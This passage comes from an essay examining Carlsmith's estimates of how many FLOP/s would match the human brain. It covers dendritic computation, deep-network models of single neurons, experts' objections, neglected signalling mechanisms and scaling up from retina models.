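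But a small network of such units can compute it, so the extra ability need not take much computation. Amodei generalized this argument. He suggested that much of what dendrites do amounts to adding up some of the neuron's inputs and applying a non-linear function to the total. Because dendrites form a tree, with branches that merge on the way to the cell body, there can't be more of these functions than there are inputs.

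Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allows 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each non-linear function, which is generous. A point neuron adds up all its inputs and applies one function, which takes 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten dendritic sub-units with 100 inputs each, every sub-unit needs 100 FLOP for its additions and 10 for its function, or 1,100 for all ten. The cell body then adds up the ten results and applies a final function, which takes another 20. The total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11 per cent more than for the point neuron. Even with as many sub-units as inputs, the total would be only about 11 times that of the point neuron.

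The number of additions stays low because of the structure of the dendritic tree. If every sub-unit could receive every input, the number would be many times higher. Spikes that travel backwards into the dendrites complicate the calculation, though the tree still limits how much one branch can affect another.

A bigger weakness is that the example counts all 1,000 inputs at every step, while the synaptic budget counts only the spikes that arrive. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives each millisecond. A point neuron then needs 1 FLOP for that spike and 10 for its non-linear function, or 11 per step. If the program also has to update 100 sub-units every millisecond, the total is 1,111 FLOP per step, about 100 times as much. With 1,000 sub-units it is about 1,000 times as much, so the tree no longer keeps the increase small.

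For the whole brain, 100 sub-units per neuron would require about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, and 1,000 would require 10^18. But most models of dendrites use far fewer. One expert recalled an estimate of about five sub-units per neuron, which by the same arithmetic comes to less than 10^16. So even where the argument fails, the increase in the compute estimate is limited as long as the sub-units are simple.

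Shaul Druckmann, another neuroscientist who spoke to Carlsmith, wasn't persuaded by arguments based on how little compute a small multi-layer network needs to model dendrites. He also didn't think it was obvious that even the standard detailed models, which have many compartments, capture everything a neuron does. He said that many dendritic effects are stronger when inputs arrive close together in both time and place, so an experiment without such inputs could easily miss them. A small network might therefore fit the available data and still leave out these effects.

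### A deep network for one neuron

The best evidence for a much higher number came out while Carlsmith was working on his review. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They trained networks to predict a neuron's voltage and output spikes in each millisecond from the spikes arriving at its synapses.

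Beniaguev et al. (2020) first modelled an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, for which a network with a single hidden unit was enough. They then modelled a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with its full dendritic tree and 12 kinds of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to fit this simulation at any width or depth they tried. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded, where each channel scans a stretch of recent activity for a pattern.

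This network explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. It predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1.

The difficulty came mostly from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. It lets through more current when the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of a synapse depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, though this was still larger than the network needed to model the integrate-and-fire neuron. The simulated dendrites still had all 12 kinds of ion channel, so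 these channels evidently add far less complexity than the NMDA receptors do.

Carlsmith calculated that the network's first layer performs about 5.7 million multiplications (1,278 inputs × 35 time-steps × 128 channels), each followed by an addition. The other six layers perform about 3.4 million more (6 × 128 × 35 × 128). That makes roughly 10^7 multiply-adds per millisecond, or 10^10 per second. Each multiply-add is two FLOP, so one neuron needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and 10^11 neurons need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The lead author told him this looked about right.

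That is two million times his central figure, and above the 10^21 FLOP/s that he thought less than 10 per cent likely to be required. Running the detailed simulation of every neuron directly might take even more, around 10^24 FLOP/s by his very loose estimate.

Carlsmith gave the result little weight. It came from a single unpublished study, and he knew of no others like it. The network also had to predict the voltage and individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. And a smaller network might work. Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, and released their data so that others could look for a more compact one.

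They also proposed a direct test. If a neuron is equivalent to a seven-layer network, it should be possible to teach the neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do this. Carlsmith agreed that success would be strong evidence for high estimates, but noted that something can be hard to predict without being good at computing. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane could do the supercomputer's other work.

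### Smaller networks for the same neuron

The journal *Neuron* published the study in 2021, after the review came out. A summary in *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, ELSC, equated one real neuron with 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons". This figure describes the same kind of network as the ten million multiply-adds, but it is much smaller because it counts units rather than the connections between them. Seven layers of 128 make 896 units, and each unit in the first layer has 1,278 × 35, or nearly 45,000, connections.

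*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller network trained on the same data. The original network has no memory, so it has to look back over recent input to make each prediction. The newer model stores a set of numbers that fade at different speeds, and at each step a small network updates them using their current values and the new input. It reached an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the original network and 266,000 for an LSTM, an older general-purpose network with memory.

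Adding up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite before any other processing cut the number of parameters again, to 8,104. A version with 5,329 parameters still scored 0.9915.

In both designs, each parameter takes part in about one multiply-add, or two FLOP, per millisecond. A network with 8,104 parameters therefore needs roughly 16,000 FLOP per millisecond to model one neuron, or about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain's 10^11 neurons. This is more than 1,000 times lower than the estimate from the original network.

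This estimate is probably still too high, because it treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells with only a few inputs. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex need to be modelled this way, the total is about 3 × 10^17.

Carlsmith was right to discount the 2 × 10^21 estimate. Within three years, a better-designed network brought the figure down to a little above the top of his range, and there's no reason to think that its 5,329 parameters are the minimum. But the new figure is still a few hundred times his default for firing decisions.

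The later work also counts against the simplest models. Spieler and colleagues fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data. Its AUC was only 0.91, and its voltage error was more than three times that of their 5,329-parameter model. Their model needed 10 to 20 stored numbers to predict accurately. They didn't test Izhikevich's model, but it stores only two, so it probably wouldn't predict accurately either.

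The results support about half of Amodei's argument. Simple addition works well within a branch, and the model gets worse if it ignores which synapses are neighbours, as one would expect if the tree matters. But after that first step, the model feeds every branch into every unit of a small network, which a tree wouldn't allow. A stricter tree might do just as well, but the results don't show that.

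All this assumes that a model has to match the simulated cell to an AUC of 0.991, which nobody has shown either. Spieler and colleagues say that the size a model needs depends on what counts as a good enough fit. A brain made of slightly less accurate copies might perform just as well or might not work at all, and none of these studies tested the copies in a working circuit.

No one in this line of work has carried out the handwriting test on a real neuron either, though Spieler and colleagues trained larger versions of their model on demanding tasks. In one task, the model read an image of 128 by 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and had to tell whether a path connected two dots. A single model neuron got this right 77 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But it used 150 stored numbers and about 100,000 parameters, and it learned by a method they don't consider biologically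 plausible. They warn against drawing conclusions from this about what real neurons can learn.

### Human neurons

The layer 5 cell in these studies came from a rat, and human neurons are bigger. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex average 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents. In simulations that Shapira and colleagues describe, a human cell from these layers could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once in different parts of its dendrites, compared with 14 for a rat cell.

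Human cells are also harder to imitate than rat cells. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained networks of the same size on detailed models of different neurons. They counted a neuron as more complex if its network fit it less well. PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* reports that the version published in 2026 covers 12 human and 12 rat cells. Shapira and colleagues compared a human and a rat cell from layers 2 and 3, and show that networks of every depth did worse on the human cell.

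This ranks neurons but doesn't show how many more FLOP a human neuron needs. The increase may be fairly small. Human cells have about twice as much dendrite and 1.8 times as many independent NMDA spikes. Even if the FLOP needed rose with the square of either number, they would increase only three- or fourfold, which would bring the estimate for the cortex to about 10^18 FLOP/s.

The speed at which neurons respond might matter too. Human cells from layers 2 and 3 can follow changes in their input at up to 400 to 600 cycles a second, while the equivalent rat cells reach only 100 to 200. A model that updates every 10 milliseconds can't represent changes faster than 50 cycles a second. If the brain makes much use of these faster responses, the bottom of Carlsmith's range is too low, at least for these cells.

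The comparison has the same weakness as the original study, though. Its targets are computer models of neurons, and much of their complexity comes from how they handle NMDA receptors. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that it's still uncertain whether NMDA spikes occur in all human neurons.

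## Neuroscientists' objections to the bottom-up count

Most neuroscientists who question Carlsmith's range do so because they doubt that anyone knows enough about the brain to decide what a model can leave out, not because they dispute his arithmetic.

Markus Meister, who studies the retina at the California Institute of Technology, starts with the simplest possible explanation and adds to it only when the evidence requires it, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). He said some of his colleagues imagine the most complicated way that something could work and then assume that nature does it that way. He does accept that a single point neuron can't reproduce everything a pyramidal cell does, because the far end of the cell's dendritic tree behaves differently from the rest. But two point neurons do fairly well and only double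 the computation.

Eliasmith also adds detail only when a simple model fails. According to Open Philanthropy, he thinks simulations like SPAUN would have been much less likely to succeed if the brain did the same tasks using mechanisms his models leave out. Zador compares the brain to a car. Someone building a car from an existing one has to copy the engine and the wheels but not the thread count on the bolts, which matters only when repairing the original. Similarly, biological detail can be vital in medicine and still be irrelevant to Carlsmith's question.

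De Schutter, who works at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, thinks it's too early to limit how much detail might matter. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019*, he describes many common simplifications as little more than habit. He also expects complexity because evolution needs parts whose functions overlap. If one protein or cell had a unique function, a single bad mutation could crash the whole system.

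This may instead lower the estimate of the computing power needed, because if several mechanisms back one another up, a computer that never mutates might need only one of them. But De Schutter also thinks neuroscientists tend to find one function for a part and stop looking for others, so a mechanism that looks redundant may also do something else.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, worries instead that simulating the brain's chemistry can take a lot of computation. The brain uses this chemistry directly, and its proteins interact whether or not anyone calculates the result. A digital computer responds only to whether voltages are above or below some threshold, not to most of what happens physically inside it, so it would have to calculate those interactions. Yet Cao also thinks that a model containing only the dynamics that matter for some set of cognitive tasks might need little computation,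 according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019). However, nobody has a principled way to identify those dynamics.

Someone can doubt Carlsmith's method without believing that the true number is high. Carlsmith quotes Stephen Larson, who co-founded a project to simulate a worm, as recommending the most conservative estimate as the default until the question is settled. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, suspects that researchers are too quick to believe the brain does whatever is currently popular in machine learning.

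### How much the experts' opinions are worth

None of these people claimed to have strong evidence for their starting point. According to Open Philanthropy, Zador said his views came mainly from gut feeling and scientific taste. He thought training also had a large influence, with people from a biology background tending to be keener on biological detail. He expected many neuroscientists to say they don't know how much computing power the brain's abilities require.

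That last remark weakens Carlsmith's frequent appeals to what he thinks most computational neuroscientists believe, because he means only those who have formed an opinion. If a large part of the field is agnostic, a majority of the rest could be a fairly small group. Readers also can't check some of the comments behind his impression, because they aren't public.

Carlsmith's sample of experts probably leans towards lower numbers, which makes this worse. He did talk to the sceptics De Schutter, Jonas, Larson and Cao. But he has the impression that each expert tends to favour either simplicity or complexity across topics. If so, an expert who thinks synapses, dendrites and chemical signals are all simple to model is offering something closer to one opinion than three. The bias matters most where Carlsmith has little other evidence, as with the brain's less-studied signals.

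### Signals the count leaves out

Carlsmith's count covers spikes, synapses and learning. Brains also send signals in at least half a dozen other ways, some of which clearly affect behaviour. Carlsmith asks whether including them would add much to the computation, which even an important signal may not do. Zador gives the example of signals that go to a whole region of the brain at once. Such a signal may be essential, but a program can represent it with very few numbers.

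Neuropeptides are the clearest case. Neurons release these large molecules into the space between cells, where they sometimes drift for hundreds of micrometres, while an ordinary transmitter crosses a gap of 20 nanometres. Nearly all neuropeptides act through a slower kind of receptor. Neurons also release them rarely. In one well-studied group of cells, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet.

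Carlsmith treats slowness, imprecision and rarity as reasons to expect that little computation is needed, though he says that none of them proves it. Rough arithmetic supports him. The brain uses more than a hundred different peptides. A program that tracked 100 of them at each of 10^11 neurons and updated every level ten times a second would make 10^14 updates a second. At a few FLOP each, that's below 10^15 FLOP/s. The total would be much higher only if peptides had to be tracked at every synapse, or if their effects inside the cell took a lot of computation to simulate.

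The argument about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, depends more on cell numbers and energy use. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the ten to one that biologists long accepted. If an average glial cell required as much computation as an average neuron, including glia would only double the total. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, so glia seem unlikely to do most of the brain's computation.

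Glia may still do some of the brain's computation. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes seem to add up evidence that what the fish is doing isn't working, and then make it change its behaviour. Astrocytes can also respond to activity at a single synapse, some of them within about 120 milliseconds. By one estimate, each human astrocyte serves about two million synapses, so comparing an astrocyte with an average neuron could understate how much computation Carlsmith's count leaves out. But his count already includes the spikes arriving at those synapses. If each arriving spike also required one addition to update an astrocyte, that would add one FLOP per spike, and his range allows up to 100.

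Electrical synapses, or gap junctions, are harder to dismiss because they are faster than ordinary synapses. They let charged particles flow directly between cells, in both directions, in a fraction of a millisecond. Eliasmith said a program can model a gap junction as a connection that it updates at every time-step instead of only when a spike arrives. If each step is one millisecond, a gap junction needs 1,000 updates a second, as many as 1,000 ordinary synapses that each receive one spike a second.

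Eliasmith doesn't expect gap junctions to add much, because they aren't very common. At one FLOP per update, 10^12 gap junctions would take 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as Carlsmith's central figure. Reaching 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his range, would take 10^14 gap junctions, about as many as the low estimate for ordinary synapses. Gap junctions could therefore plausibly raise a low estimate, but they're unlikely to raise the total above 10^17 unless each one takes far more than a few FLOP per update. Larson thinks they might also make a network's behaviour less linear and more chaotic, which would make it harder to simplify.

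Neurons also create weak electric fields that can affect their neighbours. In one experiment, a wave of activity crossed between two pieces of brain tissue that researchers had cut apart, which rules out transmission through synapses. But in another study the fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, and a resting neuron typically needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire. In a living brain, noise may drown out an effect that small. The fields also come from and act on groups of cells, which suggests that a program could model them with a simple summary. If not, it might have to divide the space between cells into tiny blocks and calculate the field in each, which could take a lot of computation.

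Carlsmith says he is least clear about whether the exact shape of a spike, or voltage changes too small to cause one, could alter what a synapse releases. For this and for gap junctions, he relies mainly on the fact that neuroscientists don't treat them as central. He grants that their view could reflect old assumptions or the limits of their instruments.

### Processes on different timescales

Several of these replies rely on slow processes needing few updates. Eve Marder of Brandeis University told Carlsmith that neuroscientists sometimes separate short-term changes from long-term ones too sharply, partly because experiments and models can only cover limited periods. In a real nervous system, processes lasting from milliseconds to years all interact.

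The effect of slow variables on the estimate depends on how often a program has to update them. Suppose each synapse has one variable that changes over minutes. Updating it once a second takes about as much computation as processing one spike per second. But if the variable interacts with faster processes in a way that requires an update every millisecond, the computation required rises a thousandfold, as it does when a program updates synapses at every time-step. One such variable per synapse is then enough to reach or exceed the top of Carlsmith's range.

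Interaction alone doesn't require recalculating a slow variable at every fast step, because a fast process can use the variable's latest value. This shortcut fails if tiny fast changes build up in ways that a coarser calculation would miss. Carlsmith lists Marder's point among the reasons his range could be too low, and he doesn't claim to have an answer to it.

### Simple circuits and the missing worm

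Larson also objects to treating the success of simple models in the retina and in a few circuits that control muscles as evidence about the rest of the brain. Simple models may happen to be good enough for those circuits, and may have failed elsewhere because they're too simple.

Carlsmith offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that the lack of success in the middle of the brain might come from poor access to the circuits there. An experimenter can control exactly what light reaches a retina and measure exactly what a muscle does. In the middle of the brain, as Meister says of his own field, researchers often don't know which features of the activity matter and which are accidents. This defence is reasonable, but it only removes a piece of evidence against simple models without adding any in their favour.

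The crab's stomach circuit from the previous section gives slightly more positive evidence. In 2004, Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of it, varying the synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different settings produced very similar rhythms. A model of this circuit therefore doesn't have to copy the biological values precisely, though it may still need the same kinds of parts.

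Larson's project, OpenWorm, set out to simulate an even simpler animal, the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*. According to notes that Carlsmith quotes, no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. If nobody can model 302 neurons well, it may seem absurd to estimate how much computing power it would take to model the human brain's 86 billion.

Carlsmith replies that computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The deep network that imitated a single rat neuron, by far the most demanding serious candidate in the review, needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Giving each of the worm's neurons a network that size would take 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 6 per cent of one V100's capacity. Researchers in 2020 had enough computing power to run such a model, but they didn't know what to put in it.

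The lack of a working worm simulation therefore undermines confidence in Carlsmith's method, though it doesn't show that brains need more FLOP/s than he thinks. He has to guess which details matter, and the field is bad at finding out, even with the worm's full wiring diagram. Larson points out that a working simulation would have helped, because researchers could have simplified it piece by piece and seen when it stopped behaving like a worm.

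Cao told Carlsmith about a similar failure with the single-celled bacterium *E. coli*, whose behaviour modellers had been unable to capture despite a lot of effort and computing power. The bacterium is a weaker comparison, because much of its chemistry keeps it alive, and a model of human task performance can leave that out. Large brain projects have also disappointed people. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later put roughly €1 billion into a project with related goals. Several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025). Carlsmith thinks such a record gives only very indirect support to high FLOP/s estimates, because brain simulations can fail for many other reasons.

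### Models built from wiring diagrams

Since the review came out, researchers have tested simple models on much larger wiring diagrams, or connectomes. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of the fruit fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They used identical integrate-and-fire neurons. They set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses in the diagram, and made it excitatory or inhibitory according to the likely transmitter. The model left out neuropeptides, gap junctions and dendrites.

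When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. People like Zador and Eliasmith would expect this kind of result. A model of the same type with 10^11 neurons would also fit within Carlsmith's range. But feeding involves a fairly short path from the senses to the muscles, so Larson's objection about selection still applies. Predicting which neurons take part in a behaviour is also much easier than reproducing everything a fly does.

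Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system, also in 2024. They fixed the wiring of 64 cell types in a model network, left the properties of the neurons and synapses unspecified, and trained the network to detect motion. Its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. So knowing the wiring and the task can make up for a lot of missing detail about individual cells.

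Experiments on the worm have given simple models less support. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring diagram didn't predict the responses well, partly because neuropeptides carried signals between neurons with no direct connection. Some of these signals took less than a second, which is faster than Carlsmith's general description of neuropeptides suggests. A model that ignores neuropeptides won't describe the worm accurately, but including them need not take much computation if the earlier arithmetic is roughly right.

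A more detailed 2024 worm model by Mengdi Zhao and colleagues connects 136 neurons, each divided into many compartments, to a simulated body that wriggles towards food. Because the model used detailed neurons from the start, its success doesn't show whether simpler ones would have worked.

The best evidence from deeper in a mammal's brain comes from the MICrONS project, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues described an artificial network with no biological detail, trained on recordings from several mice, that could predict how neurons would respond to new kinds of video. But the recordings track calcium, which rises and falls much more slowly than voltage, so they can't show whether the timing of single spikes matters. The network also predicts the activity of the visual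 cortex without having to use that activity for anything.

None of these models comes close to a whole animal. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, and that nobody has yet recorded the entire brain of any species at the level of single neurons. They think faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, may be possible within the decade for at most a few hundred million dollars. Such a model would allow the test that Larson wanted to run on the worm, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

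### Reasons the count may be too high

Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number stronger than the arguments for a higher one. He most wanted to investigate further the argument that individual neurons may be the wrong unit to count. Neurons are noisy, and Meister suggests that the brain uses huge numbers of them to represent a single variable because one neuron can't do it reliably. A computer doesn't have this problem, so it could store the variable once.

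Recordings give this some support. According to a 2017 paper by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar, about ten numbers are enough to describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that could work with those numbers directly might need hundreds of times less computation.

That assumption is doubtful, because a few numbers can describe the result of a calculation without being enough to carry it out. Laboratory animals also mostly do very simple tasks, such as choosing between two options, so their brain activity may be less varied than it could be. The argument makes it plausible that less computing power would be enough, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much less.

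Another possibility is that some tasks don't need the whole brain. A few people are born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected. In a study of patients who had one hemisphere removed or disconnected to treat severe epilepsy, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 measured before and after. Carlsmith doesn't adjust for these cases. He wants a figure that covers everything a brain can do, including surgery and calligraphy, and leaving out even 80 per cent of the neurons would lower the estimate by less than a factor of ten.

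He also tests his method on a machine whose capacity is known. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Emulating old hardware can also be wasteful. When programmers simulated the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original chip's speed on a computer whose clock was a thousand times faster.

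If neurons and synapses are like transistors, Carlsmith's range could be far too high. But this kind of count can also be too low. If the same investigator had treated each V100 in a data centre as a simple switch and counted only the messages passing between chips, the estimate would have left out nearly all the arithmetic, which happens inside the chips. Anyone who thinks neurons do complicated things internally would say that counting spikes leaves out computation in the same way.

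More data might not reveal which mistake it is. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502 processor, where they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns, but the techniques didn't show how the processor handles information. Carlsmith likewise says he doesn't see how someone who didn't know how a V100 works could correct the transistor count to get 10^14.

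## Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's second approach, the functional method, is to find how many FLOP/s an artificial system needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scale that number up by the size of the whole brain relative to the part. For example, if a program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10^13 FLOP/s. This doesn't require knowing which of the brain's mechanisms matter, just as someone who can't tell which parts of a V100 chip matter could still measure how much computing power another machine needs to do one of the chip's jobs.

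This method avoids the arguments about dendrites, glia and ion channels, because a program that does a brain region's whole job already includes everything that matters for that job. But it only works if researchers know what the region's job is, have a program that does all of it, and have a sensible way to scale up to the whole brain.

According to Open Philanthropy, Meister thinks the retina's function is fairly clear. It turns light into neural signals, does some initial processing, and supplies all of the brain's visual input. But he doubts that neuroscientists will succeed in assigning each small piece of the brain its own function, because signals injected into one region turn up in many others.

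### Moravec's calculation

In the retina, about 100 million light-sensitive cells pass signals through a layer of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. In an extract from his book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec treats each ganglion cell as reporting an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. In his experience, a robot vision program took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. He also assumed that the retina processes ten images a second, which is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images. The whole retina then needs:

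10^6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 images per second = 10^9 calculations per second

He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected the robot vision figures to be accurate. The figure of ten images a second is more doubtful, since Moravec acknowledged that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would raise the total fivefold.

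A bigger problem is that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. Carlsmith notes that it can also anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected stimulus hasn't appeared, adapt to different light levels, and suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. The retina also has many types of ganglion cells. In *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, Virgili and Marre (2025) report 23 to 32 types in macaque monkeys and explain that types that respond alike to simple test images can respond quite differently to natural ones.

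Moravec's estimate is for very efficient programs that each do the job of about a thousand neurons. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain, which he says is probably not enough to simulate one. In an essay called *ripples and puddles*, he adds that representing every neuron would take more computation, "maybe a lot", because it would rule out shortcuts that work on whole groups.

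### Networks that predict retinal spikes

Researchers have since tried to predict what individual ganglion cells send to the brain. The simplest models apply one filter to the image and then a threshold. According to Virgili and Marre, these can work well for simple test images but fail for natural scenes, even in primates. Carlsmith therefore bases his estimates on two artificial neural networks tested on natural images.

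Niru Maheswaranathan, Stephen Baccus and colleagues described the first in 2019. It is a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They trained it on recordings from salamander retinas, and its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7. A perfect model wouldn't score much higher, because the retina's responses to repeated showings of the same images correlate with each other at only about 0.8.

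Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) breaks down the network's computation by layer. The network takes in a patch of 50 × 50 pixels at 40 points in time, 10 milliseconds apart. Its first layer has eight channels of 36 × 36 units, and each unit receives input from 15 × 15 pixels over all 40 time points. Each unit's 9,000 inputs require a multiplication and an addition apiece, so the layer needs about 1.87 × 10^8 FLOP. The second layer needs only 10^7 FLOP, and the third about 10^4 for each ganglion cell. The network repeats these calculations 100 times a second, for a total of 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

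This total barely depends on how many ganglion cells the network predicts, because they all share the first two layers. The compute per cell therefore falls as more cells share those layers. Experiments typically involved 5 to 15 cells, which comes to about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Baccus could imagine one network serving 2,500 cells, which would reduce this to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith uses the lower figure and gets 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells, though he says he is unsure how many cells to assume per network.

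There is some reason to think 2,500 ganglion cells is the better choice. With that many, the network has about six units in its first two layers for every ganglion cell. According to Open Philanthropy, Baccus thinks a full model would need roughly one unit for each cell in the retina, or perhaps one for every two or three. He estimates that the retina has about 10 million cells other than ganglion cells and light-sensitive cells, or ten per ganglion cell. If the network served only ten ganglion cells, it would have more than 1,500 units for each, far more than the retina's ten.

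Eleanor Batty and colleagues built the second network in 2017, using recordings from primates. It is a two-layer recurrent network, which stores information from one time step to the next. It captured about 80 per cent of the variation that any model could explain. Carlsmith estimates that it needs about 10^5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or 10^8 FLOP/s. He attributes all of this computation to a single ganglion cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

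Neither network models the whole retina. Both take only small black-and-white images and don't adapt to changes in light. Baccus's group hadn't really tested their model in dim light, or checked whether it captures correlations between the activity of different cells, which most researchers think matter. Baccus also warned that a model can score well overall and still make serious mistakes, such as missing a tiger in the bushes.

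### From the retina to the whole brain

The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on the measure. The table lists Carlsmith's scaling factors and the resulting FLOP/s estimates for the whole brain.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Moravec | Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Batty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
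| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Moravec's figure for the retina therefore leads to an estimate of between 10^12 and 10^15 for the brain, while the two networks lead to between 10^16 and 10^20. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about basic facts such as the retina's weight, which Moravec puts at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams. That difference alone changes the estimate for the brain by a factor of 20.

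In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13. He later argued for scaling by mass and volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain have different structures and face different constraints, and preferred to scale by neuron count.

Synapses account for much of the mechanistic estimate, which is a reason to scale up from the retina by their number. But this gives too high a number if the retina's synapses are more active than the average synapse in the brain. They may be, since the brain has at least 100,000 times as many synapses as the retina but uses only about 4,000 times as much energy. The retina therefore uses at least 25 times as much energy per synapse, although its light-sensitive cells account for a good part of that.

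No scaling factor can correct for differences in what the tissue does. The retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain, and its neurons have fewer connections than neurons in the cortex, which can have tens of thousands of inputs. Signals in the retina also flow mostly in one direction. According to Open Philanthropy, Baccus thought this last difference might be the trickiest, because feedback between regions of the cortex could make timing matter to the millisecond, and a model that averages over 10 milliseconds might then fail. Carlsmith asked Baccus whether neurons in the cortex take about as much computation to model as neurons in the retina, and Baccus answered "maybe".

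Some of these differences suggest a lower number. Moravec argued that because vision is so important, evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several of the retina experts Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

### How much the high retina estimates count for

Carlsmith treats the range from 10^16 to 10^20 as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 is too low. He is very unsure how to extend the networks to a whole retina, and doesn't want to rely on a few studies that he hasn't examined in depth. He also suspects that the networks use much more computation than the retina's job requires.

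One of his reasons for this suspicion is that Moravec's estimate is so much lower, and it would surprise him if the functions Moravec left out took 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as detecting edges and movement. This isn't a strong argument, because Moravec never tried to predict spikes. A comparison with an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 is a better one. The salamander network needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a patch of 2,500 pixels, while EfficientNet-B2 needs about half as much to process ten colour images a second. Each of those images typically has around 150,000 input values, 60 times as many as the patch. The classifier names the object in the picture as well as finding edges, so it seems unlikely that the retina's job needs anything like as much arithmetic per pixel as the salamander network uses.

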